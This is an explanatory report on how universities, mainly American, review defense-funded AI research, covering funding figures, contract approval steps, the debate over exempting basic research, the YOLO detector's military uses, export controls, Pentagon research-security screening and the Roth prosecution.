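# How universities review defense-funded AI research

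## What a review of a defense contract is

Universities in many countries do artificial intelligence (AI) research funded by defense ministries, military agencies and arms companies. The work ranges from mathematics with no planned application to software for a particular drone. Universities review some of this work before signing a contract, and the form of review varies. American universities have offices that check contract terms for legal problems. Some German universities have committees that consider what harm the results could do, or a civil clause, which is a written commitment to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. Elsewhere, faculty have voted on a project, or objections from people outside the university have changed one.

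A review is any procedure in which someone other than the researcher examines proposed defense-funded research and can affect whether or how it goes ahead. Research is defense-funded if a defense ministry, military agency or arms company pays for it, whether or not the aim is a weapon. The military's own experts also read proposals, but they answer to the sponsor and are deciding whether the work is worth paying for.

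Military money has been in the field almost from the start. Pyati, in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, an article for the Association of American Universities, dates the US Department of Defense's support for AI on campus to the 1950s. The university researchers who developed neural networks had no clear military use in mind, Pyati writes, and the uses came decades later. (The department has also gone by "Department of War" since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* notes. The older name is still the main one.)

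### How much money is involved

American universities spent $10.2 billion of Department of Defense money on research in fiscal year 2024, 12.5 percent more than the year before, according to a survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation (*Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024*, 2026). That is about 9 percent of all university research spending and 16 percent of the federally funded part. Among federal agencies, only the health department funds more university research. The defense figure was $4.9 billion in 2014, so it has doubled in ten years, or grown by roughly 60 percent after inflation.

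In a separate survey of what federal agencies commit to universities for science and engineering, NCSES found about half that amount, $5.1 billion, from the Department of Defense in the same year. Part of the gap probably comes from money that reaches universities through a company or another intermediary. The university reports this money as federal spending, while the agency records it under the first recipient.

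NCSES has no separate line for AI. The nearest is computer and information sciences, where defense agencies paid for $1.15 billion of university research in 2024. All federal agencies together paid for $2.6 billion, so about 44 cents of every federal dollar that universities spent on computing research came from the military. The money is also concentrated. NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* breaks it down by university, and a few rows give the flavor:

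| University | Defense-funded research, 2024 ($ million) | Recorded under computing | Recorded under engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 1,835 | 228 | 1,120 |
| Georgia Tech | 922 | 168 | 731 |
| Penn State | 397 | 63 | 272 |
| Southern California | 137 | 94 | 29 |
| MIT | 135 | 33 | 70 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 107 | 60 | 42 |
| UC Berkeley | 47 | 0.02 | 32 |

Johns Hopkins, Georgia Tech, Southern California, Penn State and Carnegie Mellon account for more than half of the defense money in computing. Berkeley recorded only $19,000 under computing, probably because it teaches computer science in a joint department with electrical engineering. Some AI research is certainly counted under engineering, and plenty of computing research has nothing to do with AI.

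Much of this money goes to affiliated laboratories, which a university runs separately from its teaching departments, often for military work. The Johns Hopkins total includes the Applied Physics Laboratory, which spent $2.55 billion on research from all sources in 2024, more than the rest of the university combined. *UARCs*, a critical essay by the anthropologist Martin, lists fifteen universities with a laboratory that the Pentagon has designated a "university affiliated research center". Penn State (2026) reported that its defense funding rose by $43.8 million in 2025–26 and named its Applied Research Laboratory as the main source of its overall increase in spending. The figure in MIT's row is too low because NCSES counts federally funded centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, in a different survey.

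Only the government has budgets specifically for AI. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, separates "core AI" projects, which are mainly about AI, from a "crosscut" of projects mainly about something else. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* lists planned core spending for 2025 of $314 million at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and $233 million in the rest of the Department of Defense. Together these exceed the $494 million at the National Science Foundation. Companies and government laboratories share this money, so the figures are only an upper limit on what universities could have received. Budget lines for basic research can be much smaller. The Army's line for basic research in AI and machine learning was $10.3 million for 2025, with $7.0 million requested for 2026, according to HigherGov's *Artificial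 Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research*.

A single award can be larger than that whole line. The Nation recounted in an editorial against the trend that the Air Force put $15 million into an AI "accelerator" at MIT in 2019 and gave the University of Dayton an $88 million contract for work on autonomous aircraft. Howard University has a five-year, $90 million Air Force contract for AI and what the military calls tactical autonomy.

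### From the call to the signature

Most projects are much smaller and more ordinary, like the invented example used from here on. A computer scientist wants a three-year defense grant for basic research on recognizing objects in aerial images. Basic research has no specific application in view, and defense agencies fund it under that label. She intends to publish everything. A doctoral student from abroad will do much of the work. The project has no human subjects. The method could help a city count its rooftops or an air force find parked aircraft.

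A defense contract begins with a call for proposals. The Navy, Air Force and Army research offices and DARPA each post their own, and according to Granted AI's guide for applicants, *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion*, no single place lists them all. A university therefore can't easily screen calls before its staff answer them. Before applying, a computer scientist will often write to a program manager at the agency, perhaps with a short outline, and adjust the plan to what the manager wants. At this stage only she can stop the project, by deciding not to apply. Universities often rely on this choice. When MIT announced its accelerator, for example, its vice-president for research described the participants as researchers who choose to take part.

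Next, the department head, and often a dean, signs an internal form before the proposal goes out. Either could decline. Usually, though, they consider teaching loads, laboratory space and conflicts of interest, and the form has no field for the purpose of the work.

The proposal then goes to the sponsored-research office, which handles outside funding for the university. In the United States the legal applicant is normally the university, so the professor cannot submit the proposal herself, and the office can block it by not sending it. Its staff check the budget and the sponsor's rules, and make sure the university is in the federal registry of recipients, as it must be before any agency can make an award. Proposals tend to arrive a few days before the deadline, which leaves enough time to correct a budget but hardly enough to convene a committee.

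The agency then decides whether to fund the proposal, and it rejects many. If it accepts, it sends the university the terms. A grant supports the researcher's own plan, usually under standard conditions, while a contract in the strict sense buys a defined result under longer, more negotiable conditions. Here, "defense contract" covers both, as it does in everyday speech. The university's negotiators look for clauses that would let the sponsor hold back a publication, exclude foreign staff or impose secrecy. They may send the file to the export control office, which handles the law requiring a license before certain goods, software or know-how go abroad or to foreign nationals. A human-subjects board must approve any part of the project that studies people. Any of these offices can delay the work, and the university can still decline the award if the sponsor will not drop a clause.

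A contract requires signatures from both parties, but a university accepts the terms of many American defense grants by drawing on the money. For the sample project, the university's last required approval may therefore come when the proposal goes out, months before the award. By the time the award arrives, the student may be counting on a salary. A researcher can still return a grant, and a university can end one, but either is much harder than leaving a form unsigned.

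Large arrangements, such as a designated laboratory or a campus-wide partnership, follow a different process. They start with talks between the agency and the university's leaders, and may need the governing board's approval. More people hear about them, and at an earlier stage.

### Four questions and three powers

The people who can stop a project during review ask different questions. Some ask whether the project is lawful. Others ask whether it is safe from foreign access, which is a matter of research security, the measures meant to prevent foreign states from taking or influencing research. Reviewers may also ask whether the researchers can publish the results or whether the project is restricted research, meaning research that is classified or whose publication or staffing the sponsor may limit. Finally, they may ask whether the work is right to do.

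The last of these combines three concerns. Someone may worry about what the wrong people could do with the results, or about this particular sponsor, or may think that a university should not do military work for anyone. The first concern is hard to settle because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or technology can serve both civilian and military ends. With the aerial images, a colleague might accept the Air Force as a sponsor and still dislike the likely use. A pacifist would object to the Air Force's involvement even if the research could only be used to count rooftops.

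Resolving one concern in a review can make another worse. Removing the doctoral student from the sample project would satisfy anyone concerned about foreign access, but it would also turn open research into restricted research. Under the fundamental research exclusion, an American rule, openly publishable university research is exempt from most export controls, so a promise to publish everything would do much to make the project lawful. Publication would also make the method available to every air force in the world. A reviewer who considers only law and openness would see no problem with this, while one who considers harm may think it the worst possible outcome. The meaning of "passed review" therefore depends heavily on which question the reviewers considered.

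What reviewers have the power to do also matters. They may be able to advise, to set conditions or to refuse. The University of Hawai'i at Mānoa shows the difference between advising and refusing. The Navy proposed an affiliated laboratory there in 2004, and opponents held a six-day sit-in the following spring. Later in 2005, Martin writes, the faculty senate, the elected body that gives academics a part in governing the university, voted 31–18 to advise the administration to turn the laboratory down. The regents, who govern the university and had the power to refuse, approved the laboratory in September 2007, and it opened the next year.

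In practice, advice, conditions and refusals overlap. A president who dreads a public fight may treat advice against a contract as a veto. A condition that the sponsor cannot accept, such as free publication of classified results, amounts to a refusal. An office that has the right to refuse, but has never used it and would be embarrassed to do so, mostly gives advice.

### Five tests

Counting refusals is a poor way to tell whether a review works. If reviewers approve everything, they may be careless, or researchers may know the rules and drop doubtful plans before submitting them. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so it is more useful to look at how the review operates. Five properties matter most.

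Coverage is the share of relevant projects that reach the reviewers. It depends on what triggers a review. A board that meets only when research involves human participants will never see the aerial-images project. A review triggered by the sponsor's name can miss money that arrives indirectly. For example, the Pentagon's university program on hypersonic flight runs through Texas A&M, which oversees grants to other universities. One of these grants, worth $4.5 million, went to the University of Virginia, with three more universities as partners. A partner that far down the chain could easily file the work under another university's name.

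A review depends on what the reviewers know when they decide. The abstract of a basic research grant can be accurate and still leave out why the agency wants the work. Contract terms can also differ from their public description, so reviewers who have read the contract may judge a project differently from those who have only the description. In the Hawai'i dispute, the administration said that the laboratory would take no classified research for its first three years. Kyle Kajihiro, a professor there who opposed the plan, countered that the base contract classified the whole facility as "secret," so releasing any information required the Navy's approval.

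Independence concerns what the reviewers stand to gain. A sponsored-research office exists to help bring in grants, and the university keeps a share of most of them as overhead. That does not make the office's staff dishonest, and it may hardly matter on a narrow legal point, but it matters more when the question is whether the university should take the money. University leaders can have a conflict of interest too. In February 2024 the student senate at Mānoa asked the regents to end the Navy contract and pointed out that the university's president was the principal investigator (the scientist formally in charge) of a $75 million Air Force computing center that ran through the same laboratory.

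The reviewers' power depends on whether they can advise, set conditions or refuse, and on when they can do so. A committee that can refuse a proposal before it is submitted is in a stronger position than one that can refuse only after the award, when a colleague has already won the money and promised a student three years of work.

The remaining test is whether outsiders, such as students, journalists or legislators, can find out what the reviewers decided and why. Some confidentiality is reasonable because a file may contain an unfunded idea that a rival could take, or personal details about a foreign student. But a university could publish the number of cases, the kinds of objection and the outcomes without revealing such details. The Nation urged faculty and students to demand more basic information about their universities' ties to the Pentagon, namely how much money there was, how much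 of the work was classified, and whether administrators were being open about either.

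## Whether basic AI research is military research

The computer scientist with the aerial images applied for a basic research grant, and that label may affect her review more than anything else. Most basic research is openly publishable, so the fundamental research exclusion covers it. The civil clause checklist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Germany, includes a question about whether a project is pure research. Even people who want more review tend to exempt basic research. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, call for better ethics oversight of military-funded AI work at universities but advise against restricting basic AI research. The review boards proposed in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) would also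 leave basic inquiry unrestricted.

### How defense budgets define it

The US Department of Defense divides its research and development budget into eight numbered categories, which Sargent (2022) describes for Congress in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*. Basic research (6.1) is systematic study toward greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research (6.2) is study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need", but does not include developing a particular system. In 6.3, engineers build components and try them out in prototypes, and later categories include upgrades to equipment already in service. A study of why neural networks confuse textures could be 6.1. Making a network find vehicles under trees in infrared video would be 6.2, and flying that network on a test aircraft would be 6.3.

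Congress gave the Department of War $2.35 billion for basic research and $7.16 billion for applied research for 2026, according to the department's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), which requests less of both for 2027. The basic research budget was $2.68 billion in 2025. Even if universities had received all of it, it would have covered only about a quarter of the $10.2 billion in defense money they spent in 2024. Most defense-funded research at universities is therefore paid for from other budget lines, and much of it is done at affiliated laboratories. The basic share is probably much higher in an ordinary computer science department.

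### The exemption argument

The argument for exempting basic research from review is roughly that basic research has no particular use, so it can't be judged by its use. Many scientists who would never work on a missile take defense money on some version of this reasoning. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) puts the line between basic and applied research first among the moral distinctions that researchers draw when deciding whether to accept such money.

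The definition of basic research depends on what someone has "in mind" but doesn't specify whose mind, so it doesn't establish that the research has no particular use. In the same paragraph of its regulation, the department limits basic research to fields related to "long-term national security needs" and lists the military capabilities it may lead to, including detection, tracking, surveillance, guidance and navigation. A computer scientist may be thinking only about recognizing objects while her program manager is thinking about most of those capabilities.

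In the early 2000s Congress had the Department of Defense commission a study of whether it was spending basic research money on applied work. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) found that managers had not moved significant sums into applied projects, so the label is not just a cover for weapons development. But the committee also concluded that having an application in mind is a useless test for telling basic from applied research. Taken literally, the test would disqualify every researcher who had thought about applications, which the committee and the research managers agreed would be inappropriate. The committee proposed defining basic research by its potential for "broad, rather than specific, application". It also told the department to stop treating research as a sequence from basic to applied to development, because all three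 go on at once and contribute to each other. The 2017 regulation that Sargent quotes still has the old definition.

The committee's wording undermines the exemption argument, because research with broad application has many uses. The Pentagon's own advisers expected military ones. In its *DSB Report on Basic Research 2012* (2012), the Defense Science Board wrote that the Defense Department could outdo every other military in turning basic research into new capabilities if it could overcome its cumbersome purchasing system.

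Basic results in AI can also be put to use very quickly. A finding about a new alloy usually takes years of engineering before anyone can build with it. An AI group can publish a method, its code and a trained network on the same day, and someone outside the group can retrain the network on different images that week.

### What the calls for proposals contain

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, who work in computing and sociology, examined what defense agencies request when they offer research money. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. They then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 calls issued between late 2007 and late 2023. The Word files they dropped were mostly instructions and templates.

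There were 7,187 calls, too many to read closely, so they used software to choose which ones to read. They built a search engine for finding calls by keyword, date or agency. They grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which identified the programs that agencies reissue year after year. They also sorted passages into 40 themes with a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. Then they read the calls that looked most relevant, including those for three long-running basic research programs.

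Some of those programs state their military aims openly. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds individual professors, opens with the official definition and invites "blue sky" research. Its objectives include new military capabilities and training students "for the defense workforce". Its neuroscience topic describes brain-machine interfaces as a way to integrate soldiers with AI systems, whereas in 2016 the program's goal for them was to help patients recover from brain injuries. In a call for historically Black colleges and universities, the Army Research Office suggested that laser-based sensing could support artillery targeting. Another call, for research on networks of battlefield devices, offered basic research money for the core work and an optional "Enhanced Program" of applied research.

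Widder and colleagues followed the same programs over the years and noticed a pattern they call "one small problem". An agency praises a technique, points out that it works only under limited conditions, and offers money to make it work under realistic ones. In a 2021 call, for example, an agency credited reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, with "dramatic success" at chess and Go, but questioned whether it would carry over to practical problems. Opinion on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, changed quickly. In 2017 and 2018 program officers wrote of its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred it. By 2021 an agency predicted in one call that autonomous systems would do many cyber tasks within ten years.

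Influence also ran from the universities to the Pentagon. Agencies took up techniques soon after academics did, and a revision of one social science funding call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment". They conclude that the idea of basic research shelters scientists from the moral questions that military applications would raise.

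The calls are good evidence of what the agencies hoped for and weaker evidence of what researchers did. Agencies turn down many proposals, and a mathematician can write a paragraph on military relevance and then prove the theorem she had already planned to prove. Widder and colleagues did not study the contracts that followed, which they acknowledge would have deepened the work, and they describe their reading as indicative. They don't report how many basic research calls lack battlefield language, so it is hard to know how typical their examples are. They chose the DARPA programs they analyzed because the battlefield use was explicit, so that analysis doesn't show much about the "basic research" label. They are also open critics of American military power.

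Still, the fellowship's military purpose was in a public document that anyone could have read in a few minutes. A reviewer with only the professor's abstract would probably have missed that purpose.

### Judging research without knowing its use

The next step in the exemption argument was that nobody can judge research by its use if it has no particular use. That is true when no one can think of any use, which is rare in AI. More often a researcher can name five or six likely uses but doesn't know which will happen. Reviewers can still ask how likely the harmful uses are, how much harm they would do, and how much the project would add to what armies can already do. But these questions get harder to answer as the list of uses grows, and for a general enough method the answers will be the same as for every other project in the department.

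Basic research may need review even if nobody can foresee its uses, because a reviewer may care about other things. For instance, the Pentagon's wish to train students for the defense workforce does not depend on how any result turns out. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that military funding of basic research brings universities and armed forces closer, normalizes the relationship and helps people and knowledge move between them. They advise AI researchers to refuse such money where they can. Their evidence on basic research funding comes mostly from Widder and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation of that work, but their objection does not depend on a forecast about any result. Someone who thinks universities should help defend their country could accept the whole description and see it as a benefit. A review that considers only use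 would not address this disagreement.

A narrow definition of use can also permit a lot of research. Carnegie Mellon's computer science school has distinguished weapons research from other military research. Widder and colleagues note that the school classified Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

### The case for leaving basic research alone

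Defenders of the exemption can cite a lot of history. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation, a way of training a neural network by working backward from its errors. They and their colleagues mainly wanted to understand how people learn, and had support from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Pyati, writing for the universities' association, adds that early AI researchers could not have predicted what their work would be used for. A committee reviewing the paper in 1986 probably would not have foreseen a drone that recognizes tanks. If it had tried to predict military uses, it might well have blocked a method that hospitals and translators now depend on.

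Open publication strengthens the case that basic AI research is not military research. The National Research Council's committee thought basic research should come with freedom to publish and no restrictions on researchers' nationality. Under those terms the sponsor gets no exclusive benefit, and civilians can read the paper as soon as the military can. Refusing the grant would not keep the results from any army if another funder then paid for the same work, and would mostly delay the researcher.

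Most defense-funded research also never becomes part of a weapon. A reliable count would be very hard to make, but the claim is plausible because most research of any kind leads to little beyond papers. Some defense money goes to research unrelated to weapons. Sargent notes that the defense health budget pays for research on breast, prostate and ovarian cancer.

Pyati, however, tells this history to show how much the military gained from it. Her examples include a DARPA planning tool that the military used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War and the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon now uses for targeting. The universities are taking credit for military results that, by their own account, nobody could have foreseen. Both claims can be true, because a funder can expect a large program to produce some military uses without knowing which projects will lead to them, just as an insurer knows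 that some houses will burn down but not which ones. The Defense Department has long funded AI research on a similar basis. The researchers of 1986 could not have known about the drone, but they could have known who was funding them and roughly why.

A professor who signs a defense grant for machine learning today can also foresee its likely military uses far better than Rumelhart could. In January 2026, the department launched a strategy to become an "AI-first" force.

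### Three hard examples

A defense ministry might pay a mathematician to study how prime numbers are distributed. Number theory was long the standard example of useless mathematics, until cryptographers in the 1970s built public-key encryption on it. A reviewer could now guess that the ministry is interested in codes. But many other people would have to do further work before a theorem about primes helped break a code, and the same mathematics protects bank payments. Reviewers considering the likely use would have almost nothing to weigh. The argument for exempting basic research from review is nearly right in this case, although the university might still want to check whether the ministry can delay publication.

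The object detector YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a harder case. It is a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (2015) presents it as a fast, general-purpose detector that generalizes well to new domains, and acknowledges funding from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and a private award. The acknowledgment doesn't show whether the Navy paid for the work as basic or applied research. The third version of YOLO could process an image in 22 milliseconds.

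Redmon and Farhadi ended *YOLOv3* (2018), a largely joking paper, by seriously asking what people would do with object detectors. They hoped most would do harmless things, such as counting zebras in a national park, but noted that the military heavily funded vision research. A footnote added that the author had Navy and Google funding. Two years later, Joseph Redmon stopped working on computer vision, citing military applications and privacy (Synced, *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, 2020).

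By then other people were developing YOLO. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* profiles a developer who gave himself 48 hours to train two models for small piloted drones, using a later YOLO made by the company Ultralytics. According to Breaking Defense (2025), most of the algorithms that steer Ukrainian drones through their final approach derive from free open-source models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, puts the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 percent, against 10 to 20 percent without it. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026), a study from India, trained a recent YOLO to find military objects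 for both defensive and offensive operations. YOLO detectors also find buried and scattered explosives. For *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), a center for countering explosive hazards lent researchers landmines to practice on.

A reviewer looking at YOLO before 2015 could not have predicted its use in Ukrainian drones, but the general kind of use was already on record. Widder and colleagues describe a 2010 DARPA call for a smart camera on unmanned ground vehicles that could report events such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. Finding objects quickly in a video feed is itself a military task, so a reviewer had a use to consider. The aerial-images project is even easier to judge, because its images are already taken from above.

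It is much less clear that a refusal would have done any good. YOLO had two other funders, and rival detectors were about as accurate, though slower. Ukrainian developers got the software through open publication, and would have done so without the Navy. A review triggered only by defense money would have covered YOLO because of its sponsor and missed an identical detector funded by a civilian agency.

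Judging research by its likely uses hardly works for general-purpose language models. In 2023 the software company Palantir demonstrated a system in which a language model recommended military moves, including which missiles or artillery to deploy, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues recount. The system's performance slipped during the demonstration, and someone had to correct it. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use of its products early the next year. If a defense agency paid a university group to make language models summarize long documents more accurately, the likely uses would include most office work, including at a military headquarters. A reviewer could describe the likely uses of every language-model project on campus in the same way.

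Reviewers would do better to look for signs that the sponsor has already narrowed the project to a military use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of military datasets to limit autonomous weapons more than access to algorithms, which are mostly public. Consistent with this, Ukraine's defense ministry gives companies access to a training platform with 5 million labeled battlefield frames, according to the ministry's *Smart weapons*. If a grant to improve text summarization came with intercepted messages as training data, reviewers would have good reason to treat it as military research, even if the money came from the 6.1 basic research budget.

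## Export control and research security offices

Intercepted messages in a summarization grant would also concern the university's export control office, because the sponsor would probably limit who could see them and a doctoral student from abroad might not qualify. Export control officers spend much of their time on problems like this. According to COGR's *Research Security Regulations* (2025), a guide from an association of American research universities, the rules cover shipments, electronic transfers and anything a person tells or shows a foreign national. Telling or showing a foreign national something covered by the rules inside the United States is a "deemed export". A professor can therefore break export law in her own laboratory by explaining a controlled design to a student on a visa. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals.

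The two most important sets of regulations are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related services and technical data, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. ITAR generally requires a license before any foreign national sees controlled data. Under the EAR, whether a license is required depends on the technology, the person's nationality and institution, and how the person will use the technology, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026).

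AI software can fall under either set of rules. In January 2020 the Commerce Department temporarily controlled exports of certain software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial imagery. The computer scientist with the aerial images wants to build something similar. The control did not cover published software, so she could have avoided it by publishing her code.

### From the call to the license

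In principle, an export control officer starts by classifying the technology. If it is on the State Department's Munitions List, ITAR applies. If it is on the Commerce Department's list, the EAR entry shows which destinations require a license. Most other technology needs no license unless it is going to a sanctioned country or a blacklisted buyer. In practice, officers often read the call for proposals and the contract first, because open research may need no classification.

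Brown University's *Guidance on Preserving the Fundamental Research Exclusion* is unusually explicit about this reading. Brown's export control team reviews research agreements with all military sponsors and asks researchers to search the call for any mention of export controls, security restrictions, limits on foreign nationals or on publication, or government-supplied information. Any of these may mean that the sponsor does not expect open research. Brown also adds standard language to the proposal, before the agency has chosen anyone, to establish that the work will be fundamental research.

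The officer then decides whether the fundamental research exclusion applies. The exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The line between basic and applied research therefore matters little here, though it matters a lot in arguments about review. A project to find vehicles under trees could qualify if the sponsor let everyone work on it and publish the results.

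A university loses the exclusion if it accepts a sponsor's limits on publication or on who may take part. Even without such limits, the exclusion covers only the information the research produces, not controlled data the sponsor provides or physical objects such as prototypes. The University of Oregon tells departments not to decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies, and it requires a formal record of each determination.

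Brown's advice on prototypes shows how the legal question can differ from the ethical one. Equipment that a university develops with Defense Department money may fall under ITAR even if the research is fundamental, unless the agreement identifies the equipment as being for both civil and military applications. Brown therefore strongly recommends that proposals either discuss civil uses or state that the items have both uses. It tells researchers not to claim a civil use that doesn't exist, and to contact the export control team instead. A civil use would reassure a colleague worried about weapons, but the export control officer considers it to help determine which regulations apply.

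The aerial-images project would probably pass easily, because its terms are open. But if the Air Force offered her unpublished pictures from a surveillance drone as training data, the officer would have to classify them and find out whether the student could lawfully see them.

If not, the university could apply to the State or Commerce Department for a license, which might take months and might be denied. It could also write a technology control plan, which sets out who may enter the room, which computer holds the files and what each person may discuss with the rest of the group. The plan keeps controlled material away from the student but doesn't give the student permission to see it. The university could also ask the Air Force for public images or turn down the money. Brown has already limited its choices. It may accept controlled inputs for fundamental research, but it prohibits ITAR-controlled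 projects that are not fundamental research, even if a license could make them lawful.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821, under which national authorities issue or refuse licenses. Military goods come under separate national lists. The regulation exempts technology already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. The research exemption is narrower than the American exclusion, which can also cover applied research intended for publication.

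European law has no general counterpart to the US deemed export rule. A professor in Munich who emails controlled technology to Beijing needs a license, but she usually doesn't need one to explain it to a Chinese student in her office. The main exceptions are for help with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept a version of the EU's older dual-use regulation, with similar exemptions for basic research and public information. It screens foreign students mostly through its immigration system. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, people from most countries need a Foreign Office certificate before they can study or do research in certain sensitive subjects. A British university can therefore rely on the government for much of the judgment about a student that an American export control officer has to make.

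### The sponsor's own screening

American defense agencies also review the foreign ties of key researchers themselves, after choosing a fundamental research proposal but before making the award. Since 2023 the Department of War has published a matrix of criteria for these reviews, which it revises every year. The 2026 version, *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions*, has four factors and three possible outcomes: the agency cannot fund the project, it must require measures to reduce the risk, or it does not have to do anything.

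| Factor | Rules out funding | Requires mitigation (past five years) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programs | Taking part now in a "malign" program | Signs of past participation, or a co-author who takes part |
| Funding | Nothing | Money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from a foreign entity of concern |
| Patents | Nothing | Filing a US-funded invention first in one of those countries, or elsewhere without disclosing it; sharing a patent with someone at a listed entity |
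| Listed entities | Proposing to collaborate with one, or funding one | An affiliation with one, or a co-author who has one |

A malign talent program is, roughly, one in which a country such as China rewards a researcher for acts like handing over unpublished material, recruiting colleagues or concealing the arrangement. The listed entities come from thirteen government lists of foreign universities, companies and individuals. There were four lists before 2026, according to Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). Projects also may not use equipment from anyone on the lists.

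If the computer scientist had written a paper three years ago with someone at the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on one of the lists, the agency would have to require mitigation. It should not reject her over the paper, because a note to the matrix rules out co-authorship as a basis for rejection. Mitigation could mean reporting her trips abroad, an example given in Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). If she proposed the new project with the same co-author, the agency could not fund it without a waiver from a senior official.

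The agency might not consider the professor's doctoral student. The matrix covers people whom the university designates as essential to the project, such as the principal investigator, and being a student at a listed university does not count as an affiliation. The agency would mostly look at the professor's connections, while an export control officer would check what the student is allowed to see.

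A professor's former student may take a job at a listed university and put the new address on a paper about work done in the United States. The professor then has a co-author at a listed entity, which requires mitigation. Michigan State and Northwestern advise researchers to give the address where the work took place.

The Department of Defense is building a shared repository of its reviews and adding automated vetting and extra annual spot checks, according to *DoD Research Security Requirements*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco. A tie that one agency finds may therefore affect a proposal to another.

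In August 2026 the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with foreign entities of concern, end the problematic ones and report by August 31, about two weeks later. Universities that did not comply could lose their eligibility for federal research funding. The entities were mainly those on the department's "Section 1286" list, named after the section of a 2018 defense act that requires it. The July 2026 version lists 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

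The department did not name the universities, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). Neither the department nor the official explained the selection, DefenseScoop reported. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said that her council had helped draw up the first version of the list and that most of its members had since moved away from the institutions on it. Universities might now be blamed, she said, for partnerships that began before the list existed. The House China Select Committee, which had called for tougher enforcement, noted that many of the 30 had appeared in its own investigations.

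In October the department announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties it had identified, through more than 80 "termination-related actions" (*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026)). Some universities also cut ties with entities not on the list. The department praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum, including Penn State and Southern California, two of the larger recipients of defense money for computing. The figures come from the department, which did not break them down by field or say how many of the ties involved defense-funded research. Still, they show that a sponsor can get universities to review themselves very quickly when funding depends on it.

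### Roth, Penn State and Georgia Tech

The best-known prosecution of an American professor under these rules arose from a drone project. In May 2004 the Air Force gave Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company, a contract to design plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control an aircraft's flight. John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, owned a minority share of the company and consulted on the project. The Sixth Circuit recounts the case in its opinion on his appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011).

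The project had 6.2 funding, for applied research, and Roth knew that this implied export controls. For the second phase, which involved testing, he proposed two graduate students as assistants, an American and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. The company objected to Dai, so he and the company agreed that the American would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. This was in effect an improvised technology control plan, and it failed because Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports.

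The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, became involved when Roth wanted to replace Dai, who was about to finish his doctorate, with an Iranian student. The company resisted, so Roth sought support from a university contracts administrator, who sent him to Witherspoon. He told her that the project was military but that the rules did not apply because its subject was already public. She concluded that they did apply, and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad. In May 2006 he flew to China to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop with a proposal to DARPA that contained controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but he also had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

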